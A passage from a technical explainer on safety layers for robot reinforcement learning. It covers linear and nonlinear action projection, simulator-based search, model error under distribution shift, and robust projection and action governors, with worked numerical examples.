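Their evidence does not isolate the effect of linearity, however. They compare the linear layer with the Unrolling Safety Layer, which uses a nonlinear network but also estimates costs over many future steps instead of one. The linear layer in GUARD also has no drift term, although a walking robot has substantial drift. Results on other tasks are mixed. In the Defense task, where the robot must keep moving targets out of a protected circle, the linear layer reduced the Ant's cost from 46.2 to 14.8, while the Unrolling Safety Layer reduced it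 only to 25.9. In the Push task, the linear layer more than doubled the cost for the six-joint arm, which has no legs.

### Signals that give no warning

The choice of safety signal may account for part of the damage. Dalal and colleagues used the distance to each wall, which changes with every movement and so gives early warning. GUARD penalises a robot for entering a hazard and sets the target cost to zero. While the robot is outside every hazard, the current cost is zero as well, and the layer's condition reduces to

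ĝ(s)·a ≤ 0.

Far from any hazard, no action changes the next cost, so the true sensitivity is zero and any sensitivity the model learns is fitting error. The layer then rejects about half of all possible actions and removes an arbitrary component from each rejected action, which could easily disrupt a walking robot's gait. Close to a hazard, the next cost stays at zero until the action is large enough to carry the robot across the hazard's edge, which creates the same kind of kink as a foot contact.

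Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a linear layer could fail even on a simple robot. They tested it on a point robot with only two action components in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. In three environments with a single obstacle, the cost per episode with the layer was 103%, 90% and 95% of the cost without any layer. They blame highly nonlinear dynamics, as in GUARD, but the cost signal looks like a better explanation. Dalal and colleagues ran their successful tests in the same physics simulator, MuJoCo, and a point robot is about as simple as their ball or spaceship. The cost signal in Safety Gym was zero outside hazard zones and rose with depth inside them. For solid pillars, it was 1 on contact and 0 otherwise.

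A linear safety layer can still reduce violations when the safety signal is poor. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, which introduced the Unrolling Safety Layer in 2022, gave every method a cost of 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. In one task, a four-legged ant had to stay below 1.5 metres per second. It exceeded the limit on 95% of steps without a safety method and on 13% with the linear layer. The linear layer also lowered the violation rate in the other five tasks, though in one only from 5.4% to 5.2%. The paper attributes the remaining violations to the error of the linear approximation and the layer's failure to look beyond one step.

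Ju and colleagues replace the sensor reading with a learned score, which lets a safety layer account for effects further in the future while keeping the linear projection.

### Nonlinear models and gradient steps

A network that takes both the state and the action as input can represent curvature, contacts and drift. Finding the correction is harder, though, because the set of safe actions no longer has a flat boundary.

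One approach is to draw the tangent at the proposed action instead of at zero. In the earlier example, with a next signal of 0.5 + a + 0.3a², the slope at the proposed action of 0.9 is 1.54 and the predicted signal is 1.643. Following the tangent down to the limit gives an action of 0.482 and a signal of 1.052. The violation is smaller than the original layer's 0.075 because the tangent's error now depends on the size of the correction, not the size of the action. A second tangent, drawn at 0.482, reduces the violation to about 0.0005.

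Following the slope works well on a smooth curve with a single safe side. Suppose instead that an obstacle stands straight ahead, the action a is a steering command, and the next signal is 1.2 − 0.8a² with a limit of 1. Any command beyond 0.5 to the left or right is safe. If the policy proposes going straight (a = 0), the slope is zero, so a method that follows the slope never changes the command. With more complicated signals, the method can also stop at a local minimum above the limit, even though safe actions exist elsewhere.

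Before settling on the linear model, Dalal and colleagues tried a nonlinear network. It corrected actions to safe ones, but the entries of its gradient differed by orders of magnitude because the signal was much more sensitive to some action components than to others. This made the calculation unstable and slow to converge, and the step size needed careful tuning.

In 2021, Quint, Wirka and Scott described a nonlinear layer in *Safe Online Exploration with Nonlinear Constraints* that learns while the policy is running and needs no earlier data. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a similar linear model. In Safety Gym, the policy trained with the linear layer remained overly conservative, while the one trained with the nonlinear layer did not. A linear model can therefore forbid too much as well as too little. Better predictions do not guarantee fewer violations, since Dalal and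 colleagues saw a model with lower validation error produce a worse safety layer. A layer without earlier data also starts with an untrained model, so it offers little protection in the first steps.

The Unrolling Safety Layer replaces the one-step signal with a learned estimate of the discounted sum of future costs. This removes the assumption of linearity and can also account for dangers many steps ahead, such as a wall within the stopping distance. If a network perfectly predicted the signal 0.5 + a + 0.3a², the layer, moving along the gradient in steps of 0.05, would go from 0.9 to 0.4 in ten steps and stop there, 0.04 below the best action of 0.44. A smaller step would come closer but need more iterations.

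The method still depends on the accuracy of the learned estimate, and its designers note that the steps do not always converge even to a local optimum. To keep the starting point close to a safe action, they also train the policy with a penalty on predicted future costs above a threshold. An experiment on the ant with the speed limit separated the two parts, over five random seeds:

| Method | Steps above the speed limit |
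|---|---|
| No safety method | 95.3% |
| Gradient correction only | 38.9% |
| Linear safety layer | 12.7% |
| Penalty in training only | 5.1% |
| Penalty and gradient correction | 0.6% |

On its own, the nonlinear correction did worse than the linear layer. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which changed what the policy proposed, and the correction handled the remaining cases. This may also explain why the Unrolling Safety Layer achieved so little in GUARD, whose description of the method includes the correction but not the penalty. In other tasks, the penalty and correction together had lower violation rates than the linear layer: 0% versus 7.0% for balancing a pole, 0.2% versus 6.3% for a robot arm pushing a cube, and 0.9% versus 2.6% for driving.

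Because of these steps, the Unrolling Safety Layer needed 2.5 milliseconds per action on a desktop computer, compared with 0.8 for the linear layer. That still allows 400 actions per second, which is fast enough for many robots.

### Searching with a simulator

The Implicit Safe Set Algorithm does not use gradients. It tests candidate actions in a simulator before the machine executes one. The simulator must be able to start from the current state, apply an action and return the next state. The prediction accounts for curvature, drift and contacts as accurately as the simulator reproduces them.

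When the policy's proposed action is unsafe in the simulator, the algorithm picks several random directions in action space. Along each one, it takes steps of doubling length until it reaches a safe action. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last unsafe action and the first safe one until it has located the boundary closely enough. It returns the boundary point nearest to the proposed action.

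In the one-dimensional example, a search downward from 0.9 with a first step of 0.05 tries 0.85, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.15. Only the last is safe. Halving the interval between 0.55 and 0.15 six times then locates the boundary, near 0.44, to within 0.01. The search also works for the obstacle straight ahead, because it does not need a slope to start moving.

If every direction fails, the algorithm lays a grid over the whole action space and refines it until it finds a safe point. Zhao and colleagues prove that this succeeds after finitely many tries whenever a safe action exists. The action it returns may not be the closest safe one, and the worst-case number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the number of action components. With ten grid values per component, two components require 100 calls and twelve require a trillion.

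To deal with inertia, the algorithm constrains a *safety index* that combines distance and speed. In the version used in the experiments, the index is

φ = σ + d_min − d + k · (closing speed),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed and σ is a small extra allowance. The state counts as safe while φ ≤ 0 and d ≥ d_min. This is the same idea as the 1.8-second barrier, with k in place of 1.8. For very short time steps, the design rule requires k to be at least the top speed divided by the maximum braking. A vehicle limited to 4 metres per second, with brakes of 2 metres per second squared, needs k to be at least 2 seconds, slightly more than the earlier barrier allowed.

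Zhao and colleagues prove that, with a suitable index, the system never leaves the safe set. The proof covers round robots and obstacles on a flat surface, with deterministic motion and at most one critical obstacle at a time. They also assume that the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turn rate within its limits.

The length of the control interval matters here as well. In a small test, a robot had to steer clear of an obstacle, with a new command every 0.01 seconds. When the algorithm checked actions over a step a thousand times shorter, as if time were continuous, the index jumped to a large positive value partway through the run. When it used the real step, the index fell steadily below zero. For the real step, Zhao and colleagues bound the part of the change in φ beyond second order in the step length by a constant times

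T²(e^{|ω|T} − 1),

where ω is the turn rate relative to the obstacle. For short steps, doubling T multiplies this bound by about eight.

In eight Safety Gym environments with five random seeds each, the Implicit Safe Set Algorithm had no violations. It earned 95% of the reward of the other safe learning methods on average, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. However, the comparison with the linear layer was uneven because the linear layer had to learn from a cost that was zero until the robot was already in trouble, while the algorithm received distances and speeds.

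It also had a perfect model, because it tested each action in the same MuJoCo simulation that served as the robot's world and then restored the earlier state. The experiments therefore measured how well the search works without model error. On a real machine, the simulator's error at the executed action would replace the linear model's, and locating the boundary to within a thousandth would be of little use if the simulator had the wrong friction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on data could stand in for the simulator, in which case safety would again depend on how well a learned model predicts the results of the actions the search selects.

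## Why is the model often wrong where it is needed most?

A more flexible network can remove the linearization remainder, but it still learns only from the states and actions in its data. A safety layer depends on its model near the constraint limit and at the speeds a trained policy reaches, and data collected before training usually has few examples of either. Policy training can make this worse, because it favours actions whose danger the model underestimates.

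### Few records near the limit

On a real plant, a backup controller often takes over when a measurement crosses its limit. Dalal and colleagues imitated this by ending each random-action episode at the first violation, so they collected less data near the limit.

Suppose a signal starts at a random point between 0 and 1 and moves in small random steps until it reaches either end. The density of records at position x is proportional to x(1 − x). The middle tenth of the range gets 15% of the records, and the tenth at each end gets 2.8%. A time limit evens this out somewhat, because shorter episodes stay closer to their starting points.

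With so few records near the limit, a small network can miss whatever is different about that region. If the floor slopes down over the last half metre before the wall, the same command makes the warehouse vehicle roll farther there than elsewhere. Least squares gives every record the same weight, so a model that treats the whole floor as flat can still have a low average error.

The data stop once the signal crosses the limit. The last record of an episode may show an action that took the signal over the limit, but no record shows which actions bring it back, so the layer has to extrapolate after a violation.

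The Ball tasks avoided part of this problem. Their episodes ended only at the walls, 0.1 beyond the limit that the layer enforced, so the data covered both sides of that limit. A plant whose backup controller takes over at the enforced limit would have no data from beyond it.

### Speeds that random actions never reach

Random actions mostly cancel each other out. Suppose the vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, so each tenth of a second changes its speed by at most 0.2 metres per second. After two seconds at full throttle, it is moving at 4 metres per second. After 20 uniformly random actions, the standard deviation of its speed is

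0.2 × √(20/3) ≈ 0.5 metres per second.

A speed of 4 metres per second is almost eight standard deviations from the mean, so it will practically never appear in the training data. But a policy rewarded for quick deliveries may drive at that speed all the time. Statisticians call this mismatch between the training data and the data a model receives in use *distribution shift*.

The network has to extrapolate at speeds outside its training data. Suppose the brakes deliver a fraction 1 − 0.03v² of the commanded deceleration, where v is the speed in metres per second, and the training data covers speeds up to 1 metre per second. Over that range the fraction falls from 100% to 97%, and a network can fit it almost perfectly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so they continue in a straight line far from their data. Extending the slope at 1 metre per second gives 79% at 4 metres per second, but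 the true figure is 52%. The model then overestimates the braking by about half, and a correction achieves only about two thirds of its predicted effect.

The shift also continues during training, because each update to the policy changes which states it visits. A model that was accurate for an earlier policy may be wrong for the current one.

### A better fit and a worse safety layer

Dalal and colleagues compared data in which the object took a new random action at every step with data in which it kept one random action for the whole episode. The fixed actions gave better regression accuracy but a worse safety layer. Dalal and colleagues concluded that it matters how exploratory the data is, and that a low validation error (the error on records held out of training) does not guarantee a good layer.

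The form of the linear model suggests two possible causes. One is the missing drift term, which matters in the Spaceship tasks. Without it, the learned sensitivity to the action can come to include the drift. An object that starts at rest and keeps the same thrust always drifts in the direction of that thrust. After ten steps, it moves 21 times as far in the next step as that step's thrust alone would move it. Training on fixed actions can therefore lower the prediction error while making the learned effect of the thrust many times too large. Choosing a new random action at every step largely prevents this.

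The other possible cause is that fixed actions leave the direction of the sensitivity undetermined. Suppose the vehicle's action sets its velocity, and the state includes the current velocity, as in the Ball tasks. During a fixed-action episode, one can then infer the action from the state. If the vehicle is moving at 4 metres per second toward the wall and 4 sideways, the true sensitivity (0.1, 0) and the false one (0.05, 0.05) both predict a change of 0.4 metres, so every record from the episode fits both equally well.

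The difference appears when the policy does something new. At 9.2 metres, it proposes the action (4, 0), which drops the sideways motion and drives straight at the wall. The second model predicts a position of 9.4 metres, so the layer leaves the action unchanged and the vehicle ends up at 9.6. Validation records from the same kind of episode would not have revealed the problem.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the general problem. Engineers train a dynamics model to fit its data, then use it to earn reward, but a good fit does not ensure high reward. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about safety and propose looking for *decision-critical errors*, those that change a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans count as feasible.

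Two invented models show how misleading an average can be. Each has 1,000 test records, of which 20 are corrected actions at the limit.

| | Error on 980 ordinary records | Error on 20 corrected actions | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | +0.08 | 0.015 |
| Model B | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.050 |

Model A looks more than three times as accurate, but every one of its corrections ends in a violation. With Model B, none does.

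A better test would run the current policy with the safety layer and record the signed error e(a) at the executed action, counting only steps where the layer intervened or the system was close to the constraint limit. The sign matters because squaring the errors would hide the difference between a violation and unnecessary caution. Engineers would need to repeat the test as the policy changes, and each repetition would require operating close to the limit.

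### How training favours the model's mistakes

Even if the model's errors were random and averaged zero, the policy would not encounter them at random. Suppose the warehouse has five loading bays along the wall. The true sensitivity is 0.1 at all of them, but the network has a different error at each. The vehicle is at 9.2 metres, the limit is 9.5, and the policy earns more reward for approaching faster.

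| Bay | Learned sensitivity | Fastest approach the layer allows (m/s) | True next position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 2.50 | 9.45 |
| B | 0.11 | 2.73 | 9.47 |
| C | 0.10 | 3.00 | 9.50 |
| D | 0.09 | 3.33 | 9.53 |
| E | 0.08 | 3.75 | 9.58 |

Early in training, the policy tries all five bays. It proposes high speeds everywhere, and the layer reduces each one to the fastest speed its model predicts to be safe. Bay E gives the most reward because the model underestimates the danger most there. Each update makes the policy a little more likely to choose bay E, until it goes there almost every time. The sensitivity errors still average zero across the warehouse, but on the policy's route the vehicle overshoots by 0.075 metres at every approach.

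More options make the effect stronger. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the largest of 100 and 3.2 for the largest of 1,000. A neural network makes similar errors in similar states, so the number of independent options is much smaller than the number of states.

The selection effect is weaker when violations reduce the reward. In the tasks of Dalal and colleagues, a violation ended the episode, so a policy that kept choosing the equivalent of bay E would have lost all its later reward. The effect should be strongest where the reward has no safety term. *FAITH* (2026), a design for robots with many joints, deliberately omits safety from the task reward and leaves it to a learned filter, so the reward does not directly penalize the policy for the filter's errors.

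Theory suggests that such errors are hard to avoid completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the sets of states and actions are finite and the set of possible policies is large. However, the theorem concerns rankings by total reward, and it shows only that a misranked pair exists. Training may never reach that pair, and the difference between the two policies may be tiny.

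Experiments have found the selection effect in a related kind of safe reinforcement learning, which limits the total cost over an episode. A network called a cost critic estimates the future cost, and the policy moves toward actions with lower estimates whenever the total is too high. If Q(a) is the true cost of an action and ε(a) is a random error with mean zero, then

E[min (Q(a) + ε(a))] ≤ min Q(a),

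where both minima run over the actions. The lowest estimate is on average too low, which is another case of the optimizer's curse.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared a critic's cost estimates with the average cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often broke its constraint. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for two other algorithms, using 1,000 episodes for each true value, and found that they consistently underestimated the cost across several environments.

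These results apply only partly to safety layers. A cost critic learns partly from its own later estimates, so an underestimate can spread from one state to another. A one-step model learns from measured signals and does not have that problem. A policy behind a safety layer also gains only from predictions low enough for the layer to allow a high-reward action, and lowering them further brings no benefit.

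The closest evidence is an experiment by Thind and colleagues, in which a solver's answers broke a learned constraint far more often than random points equally close to the boundary. However, the solver optimised each answer separately and did not train a policy. None of these studies isolates the effect in a projection layer. A direct test would be to freeze the model, train a policy through the layer, and check whether the signed errors at the policy's actions grow during training.

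*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) raises the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain, to account for model error. This helps against selection only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model underestimates the danger.

### What filtered data leave out

Records collected while the safety layer is running could help improve the model because they come from the current policy and include many actions near the limit. But for a given state, every corrected action lies on the predicted boundary, so the records provide little evidence of what a smaller or larger correction would have done.

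Suppose the vehicle is at 9.2 metres and the layer, using a sensitivity of 0.1 and no drift, always reduces the vehicle's speed to 3 metres per second. The vehicle keeps arriving at 9.6 metres instead of 9.5. A sensitivity of 0.133 would explain this, and so would a sensitivity of 0.1 with a drift of 0.1 metres per step. The safe speed is 2.25 metres per second under the first explanation and 2 under the second. If engineers adopt the first but the second is true, the vehicle will still overshoot by 0.025 metres.

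Exploration noise does not solve this if it enters before the layer. The policy may propose anything from 3.5 to 4.5 metres per second, but the layer turns every proposal into 3. With two action components, the layer removes variation across the predicted boundary but keeps variation along it. An error in the model's sensitivity along the boundary is therefore easier to detect from the log than an error in its sensitivity across the boundary. Noise added after the layer would be more informative, but it would also push some actions over the limit.

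A successful layer also produces fewer and fewer examples of failure. Ju and colleagues warn that their safety score could then fit the mostly safe recent data and no longer reflect earlier failures, so they keep unsafe records in a separate store and draw 80% of each training batch from it. *FAITH* likewise keeps old records of unsafe and near-boundary steps. This preserves what the model has learned, but the old records don't cover speeds that no earlier policy reached.

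### Retraining while the policy learns

Updating the model during policy training should reduce distribution shift, because the new records come from the states the policy now visits. Dalal and colleagues tried this and saw no benefit over training the model once beforehand. Their tasks may have left little room for improvement, because each took place in a small enclosed area or a corridor, the random episodes started at random positions, and the layer already prevented every violation.

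In *SafeRL-Kit*, a toolkit for autonomous driving, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead trained the linear model alongside the policy, citing distribution shift. They added a warm-up period with a ratio of 0.2 to avoid meaningless corrections from an untrained model. On a run of 500,000 steps, that would leave the first 100,000 without protection.

The layer was tested on two simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. In the first, a small race car had to stay below 1.5 metres per second. In the second, a car had to reach a series of markers in heavy traffic without colliding or leaving the road.

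| Method | Speed limit: share of unsafe steps | Traffic: share of unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear safety layer | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Penalty in policy training | 0.02 | 0.01 |

An unconstrained policy broke the speed limit on nearly every step, so the layer helped. If the 0.33 covers the whole run, the warm-up could account for up to 0.2 of it. When discussing overall performance, Zhang and colleagues put the share in the speed task at about 10% and attribute it to the linear approximation and to the layer looking only one step ahead. The cost signal also stayed at 0 until the car was unsafe, so it gave no warning. Because they did not test a model trained beforehand, we can't tell from the results whether joint training helped.

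The loading-bay example illustrates how retraining might go. The policy settles on bay E and overshoots, and the new records correct the model there. The policy then moves to bay D, and the same thing happens. After two rounds of violations, the layer allows 3 metres per second at bays C, D and E, but still less at A and B. The policy gains nothing by returning to A and B, so it never collects the records that would correct the model there. In this example, retraining removes the dangerous errors one violation at a time and leaves the overcautious ones in place. A real network is messier, because correcting its output for one state also changes its output for others.

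Collecting more random data may not make the model accurate enough. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a safety layer's cost model on a million random steps, then trained a policy with the layer in place. In the task, PointPush1, a simple robot had to push a box to a goal without running into hazards. The layer performed poorly, with less reward and more cost than their own method, which plans a path around the obstacles. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate cost function.

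A million steps is 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, as many episodes as Dalal and colleagues used for each task. But a robot moving at random seldom pushes a box any distance, so its records probably contain few of the situations that a trained policy creates. The experiment does not separate this explanation from others, such as that Safety Gym's cost signal gives no warning outside a hazard, or that the competing method had an easier task because it received the obstacles' measured positions.

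### A mismatched simulator on a four-legged robot

Ju and colleagues tested what happens when the model behind a projection no longer matches the robot. They simulated a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and trained on flat ground with randomly varied masses, joints and contact properties. They then tested it on flat and uneven ground, doubling the strength of the random pushes in one set of tests and adding action noise with a standard deviation of half the action range in another. They varied how often the disturbances occurred and averaged the results over five seeds.

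They compared two versions of their learned safety score. The state-only version runs the proposed action through a simulator with standard (nominal) settings and scores the predicted next state. The state-action version learned from what actually happened after similar actions, and it scores the current state and proposed action directly. Both use the same one-constraint projection.

The nominal simulator sometimes made large errors when the robot was pushed hard on uneven ground. In one recorded run, at around steps 175 to 190, the score for its predicted next state fell to about 0.5, the threshold for a safe state, while the score for the state that actually followed stayed close to 1. The layer therefore changed the robot's actions unnecessarily. Ju and colleagues point out that the same mismatch could hide a real danger if the error had the opposite sign, but that did not happen in this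 run.

In the tests with pushes, the state-action version had higher success rates and returns. With action noise, it was slightly better when the noise was infrequent, but the state-only version was better when the noise was frequent. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the state-action version's direct dependence on the action. Distribution shift is a compatible explanation, since strong pushes and uneven ground make the simulator's predictions wrong, while large action noise produces actions that were rare in the learned score's training data.

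The score was learned from real outcomes, but it still missed more failures on new terrain. Under strong pushes, the state-action version classified 8.0% of failing episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground, while its overall accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 58.0%. The two measures must use different counts, because error rates this low would normally imply a much higher accuracy. On flat ground, a competing predictor had almost the same accuracy, 62.0%, but classified 16.8% of failing episodes as safe.

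Looking further ahead did not always help. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the most consistent results. At 50 steps, the score was more prone to overfit the training conditions and became too cautious in new ones, which reduced the return and sometimes the success rate. Even so, the robot fell less often with the state-action version than with the same kind of policy and no safety layer, on both kinds of ground and under both kinds of disturbance.

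## How does robust projection allow for model error, and when does it leave no action?

Better data reduce model error but seldom remove it, so many safety layers also allow for it. Some keep the constrained signal a fixed distance inside its limit. Others search for an action that would be safe under every model the engineers still consider possible. If the uncertainty is large enough, no such action exists and the layer needs a fallback.

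### A constant margin

With a constant margin δ, the layer enforces C − δ instead of C, as Dalal and colleagues did with their inner limits. The constraint then holds whenever the model error at the executed action is no larger than δ.

This works well if the error hardly depends on the action. Suppose an uneven floor can make the warehouse vehicle roll up to 0.05 metres farther than predicted, whatever the command. With the limit set to 9.45 metres instead of 9.5, the layer allows a speed of 2.5 metres per second when the vehicle is at 9.2 metres, and the vehicle reaches 9.5 metres at worst. A barrier filter can do the same by requiring a predicted h(s′) of at least (1 − η)h(s) + δ. This prevents errors of up to δ from building up over many steps, as they can without the margin.

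An error in the learned sensitivity has a larger effect when the action is larger, so a constant margin has to cover the largest action available. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the signal is 0.6 and the limit is 1.0. The learned sensitivity (0.8, 0.2) differs from the true one, (1.0, 0.5), by a vector of length 0.361. If each action component can range from −1 to 1, the longest action has length 1.41, and the margin must be 0.361 × 1.41 ≈ 0.51. The signal is only 0.4 below the limit, which is 0.11 less than the margin requires, so the layer would reject even the zero action, which leaves the signal at 0.6.

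A margin of 0.169 is exactly enough when the policy proposes (0.8, 0.6), as it did in that example. If the policy proposes (0, 1) instead, the model predicts a signal of 0.8, which is below the tightened limit of 0.831. The layer therefore lets the action through, and the true signal reaches 1.1.

### A margin that grows with the action

Suppose the engineers know only that the true sensitivity lies within a distance ε of the learned one. Every possible g is then ĝ plus some vector of length at most ε. The worst of these vectors for a given action a points in the same direction as a, and it adds ε‖a‖ to the signal. An action is therefore safe under all of the possible models exactly when

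ĝ(s)·a + ε‖a‖ ≤ R, where R = C − c̄(s).

Here R is the remaining room, the distance from the current signal to the limit. *Robust projection* returns the closest action to the policy's proposal that meets this condition. The margin ε‖a‖ is zero for the zero action and doubles when the action doubles. If the model also has a drift term b̂(s), engineers subtract from R both the drift and a constant δ that covers the drift error and the linearization remainder.

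Moving ĝ(s)·a to the right-hand side leaves the length of a vector on the left and a linear expression on the right. This form of inequality is a *second-order cone constraint*, named for the cone formed by points whose height is at least their distance from a vertical axis. The allowed actions form a convex set: any action on the line segment between two allowed actions is also allowed. Standard solvers can therefore find the closest allowed action reliably.

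With a single constraint, the solution is a small change to the earlier closed form:

q = μ(s) − λĝ(s)

a* = (1 − λε/‖q‖) q.

The layer first makes an ordinary correction to get an action q, then shortens q by λε because the effect of a shorter action is less uncertain. If λε exceeds ‖q‖, the layer returns the zero action. No simple formula gives λ, but the layer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval until the constraint holds with equality.

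In the example, with ε = 0.361, the calculation runs as follows:

- Multiplier: λ ≈ 0.5566
- Ordinary correction: q ≈ (0.355, 0.489), with a length of 0.604
- After shortening by 0.361 × 0.5566 ≈ 0.201: a* ≈ (0.237, 0.326), with a length of 0.403
- Predicted signal: 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.237 + 0.2 × 0.326 ≈ 0.855
- Margin: 0.361 × 0.403 ≈ 0.145, which brings the total to 1.00
- True signal: 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.237 + 0.5 × 0.326 ≈ 1.00

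Without the margin, the true signal reached 1.22. With it, the correction's length rises from 0.44 to 0.63, the same length as a perfect model's correction. The robust action is close to ideal here because the sensitivity error points within 3 degrees of that action, so the worst case nearly occurs. If the learned sensitivity had been correct, the same layer would have stopped the signal at 0.855 and left the remaining room below the limit unused.

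If ε is too small, the protection is only partial. Halving it to 0.18 gives the action (0.288, 0.404) and a true signal of 1.09. In general, the violation is at most the amount by which ε falls short of the model error, multiplied by the length of the action. Here that is about 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.09.

A single ε allows for the same size of error in every direction. If engineers know that the first entry of ĝ is wrong by at most 0.2 and the second by at most 0.3, the margin becomes 0.2|a₁| + 0.3|a₂|. In this example, the layer then returns (0.24, 0.32), the same action that the true sensitivity would give.

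As long as R is positive, robust projection always has an answer, because the zero action is safe under every model. The difficulty starts when R is negative, either because the signal has already crossed the limit or because the drift will carry it across. The best direction is then straight against ĝ. Each unit of action lowers the predicted signal by ‖ĝ‖ but adds ε of uncertainty, so the action needs a length of

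|R| / (‖ĝ‖ − ε).

With the signal at 1.1 in the example, this is 0.1 / (0.825 − 0.361) ≈ 0.22, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary layer. If ε were 0.9, no action of any size would be enough, because the set of possible models would include one in which the action has no effect and others in which it has the opposite effect.

### Worst-case bounds on the dynamics and the barrier

A barrier filter can be wrong about the barrier as well as the dynamics, for example when a robot estimates its distance from an obstacle with a noisy sensor. Long and colleagues assume bounds on three errors: e_h for the barrier's value, e_∇ for its gradient and e_F for the dynamics. Write y = (1, a) for the action with a 1 in front, so that F̂y is the predicted rate of change of the state, including drift. The robust condition is

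∇ĥ·F̂y + α(ĥ − e_h) ≥ e_∇‖F̂y‖ + e_F(‖∇ĥ‖ + e_∇)‖y‖.

Without errors, this condition is the ordinary barrier condition. The right-hand side is the margin, which stays positive even at zero action because the drift is uncertain too. The derivation assumes the worst case for each error separately, but these worst cases may never all occur together, so the condition can reject actions that are safe under every allowed model.

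In their 2022 experiments, Long and colleagues used neural networks to obtain the bounds. They trained a model of a small wheeled robot on 40,000 short sequences of random commands and ran it 100 times per prediction, each time with a different random 5% of its units switched off. They set the bound at 3.89 standard deviations of the results, which corresponds to 99.99% confidence for a normal distribution. A second network estimated the distance to obstacles from laser scans in a similar way. These bounds are statistical estimates, although the theorem assumes they are certain. At the highest noise level, the distance network's estimated error averaged 0.024, while its measured error averaged 0.046.

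They also tested a probabilistic version, which requires the mean of the barrier condition to exceed zero by √(P/(1 − P)) standard deviations so that the condition holds with probability at least P. This rule works for any distribution with that mean and variance, so it is strict. For P = 0.99, it requires almost 10 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a normal distribution.

The robot had to follow a path through ten simulated environments with unknown obstacles, ten times each. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

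| Laser noise | No margin | P = 0.2 | P = 0.8 | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 65% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 72% | 96% | 100% |

The robust program took 12 milliseconds per step instead of 9. Most of the benefit probably came from allowing for errors in the obstacle map, since the learned dynamics were accurate and the simulation added no disturbances. In one run, the larger worst-case bounds left no feasible path on one side of an obstacle, so the robot went around the other side. Long and colleagues warn that large bounds can make the whole program infeasible.

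### The robust action governor

The *robust action governor* deals with infeasibility before the machine starts. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, use a linear model

s′ = As + Ba + Ew,

where A, B and E are known matrices and w is a disturbance that can take any value in a known set. The governor picks the closest action to the policy's proposal for which the next state lies in a safe set whatever w turns out to be.

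A computer works out the safe set in advance. It starts with an unsafe set, made up of the states that break a constraint. It then adds every state from which, for each available action, some allowed disturbance leads into the unsafe set, and repeats this until the unsafe set stops growing. The remaining states are the safe set. From any of them, at least one action within the actuators' limits keeps the next state in the safe set under every allowed disturbance, so the governor always has a safe action available.

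Suppose the warehouse vehicle's brakes normally slow it at 2 metres per second squared, but may manage as little as 1.6 on a dusty floor. At 4 metres per second, the stopping distance is then up to 5 metres instead of 4. The governor would therefore exclude a state 4.5 metres from the limit at that speed, even though it would be safe with normal braking.

Li and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated car following another. The car had to keep a time gap of 1 to 2 seconds and could accelerate or brake at up to 3 metres per second squared. The disturbance was the leading car's acceleration, bounded at 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction. They took this bound from the FTP-75 driving cycle, a standard record of city driving. In 20 training experiments, the car never broke the constraint, and each step took about 30 milliseconds.

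The leading car's movements in training came from the same driving cycle, so the experiments could not show what happens outside the bound. A real driver can brake several times harder than 1.5 metres per second squared in an emergency. The computation of the safe set also stopped after ten rounds, each covering half a second of driving. Unless the set had stopped changing by then, it guarantees only that the car can avoid a violation for the next five seconds.

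*Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a later version that adds uncertain parameters. In its example, a magnet pulls a tool tray on a spring toward a workstation, where the tray must arrive slowly. The mass is between 0.5 and 1.5 kilograms, the magnet pulls with up to 10 newtons, and an unknown force of up to 1 newton acts on the tray.

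The new version scales the uncertainty about the mass with the force, as robust projection does with ε‖a‖. Treating that uncertainty as a constant disturbance would be very cautious. At full force, the acceleration is anywhere from 6.7 to 20 metres per second squared, which is up to 6.7 from the middle value, and a constant bound would have to allow for that much error even when the magnet is off. The next state is linear in 1/mass, so the governor needs to check only the lightest and heaviest trays. If both stay within the same convex piece of the safe set, every tray in between does too.

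Li and colleagues found no violation in 500 trials with random masses and forces, or in a test with the worst possible force. The tray also stayed within its limits while a policy learned to handle a mass and a distance that it was not originally designed for. The proof that an action always exists only needs the sets in the calculation to be non-empty, closed and bounded from some round onward.

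These examples had two or three state variables, and the computation needed to calculate the set rises steeply with more. To save time during operation, Li and colleagues also trained a network to imitate the governor. The network needed over 95% less computing time, but it can violate constraints because the policy's actions again pass through a learned approximation before reaching the machine.

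### Learning the error with a Gaussian process

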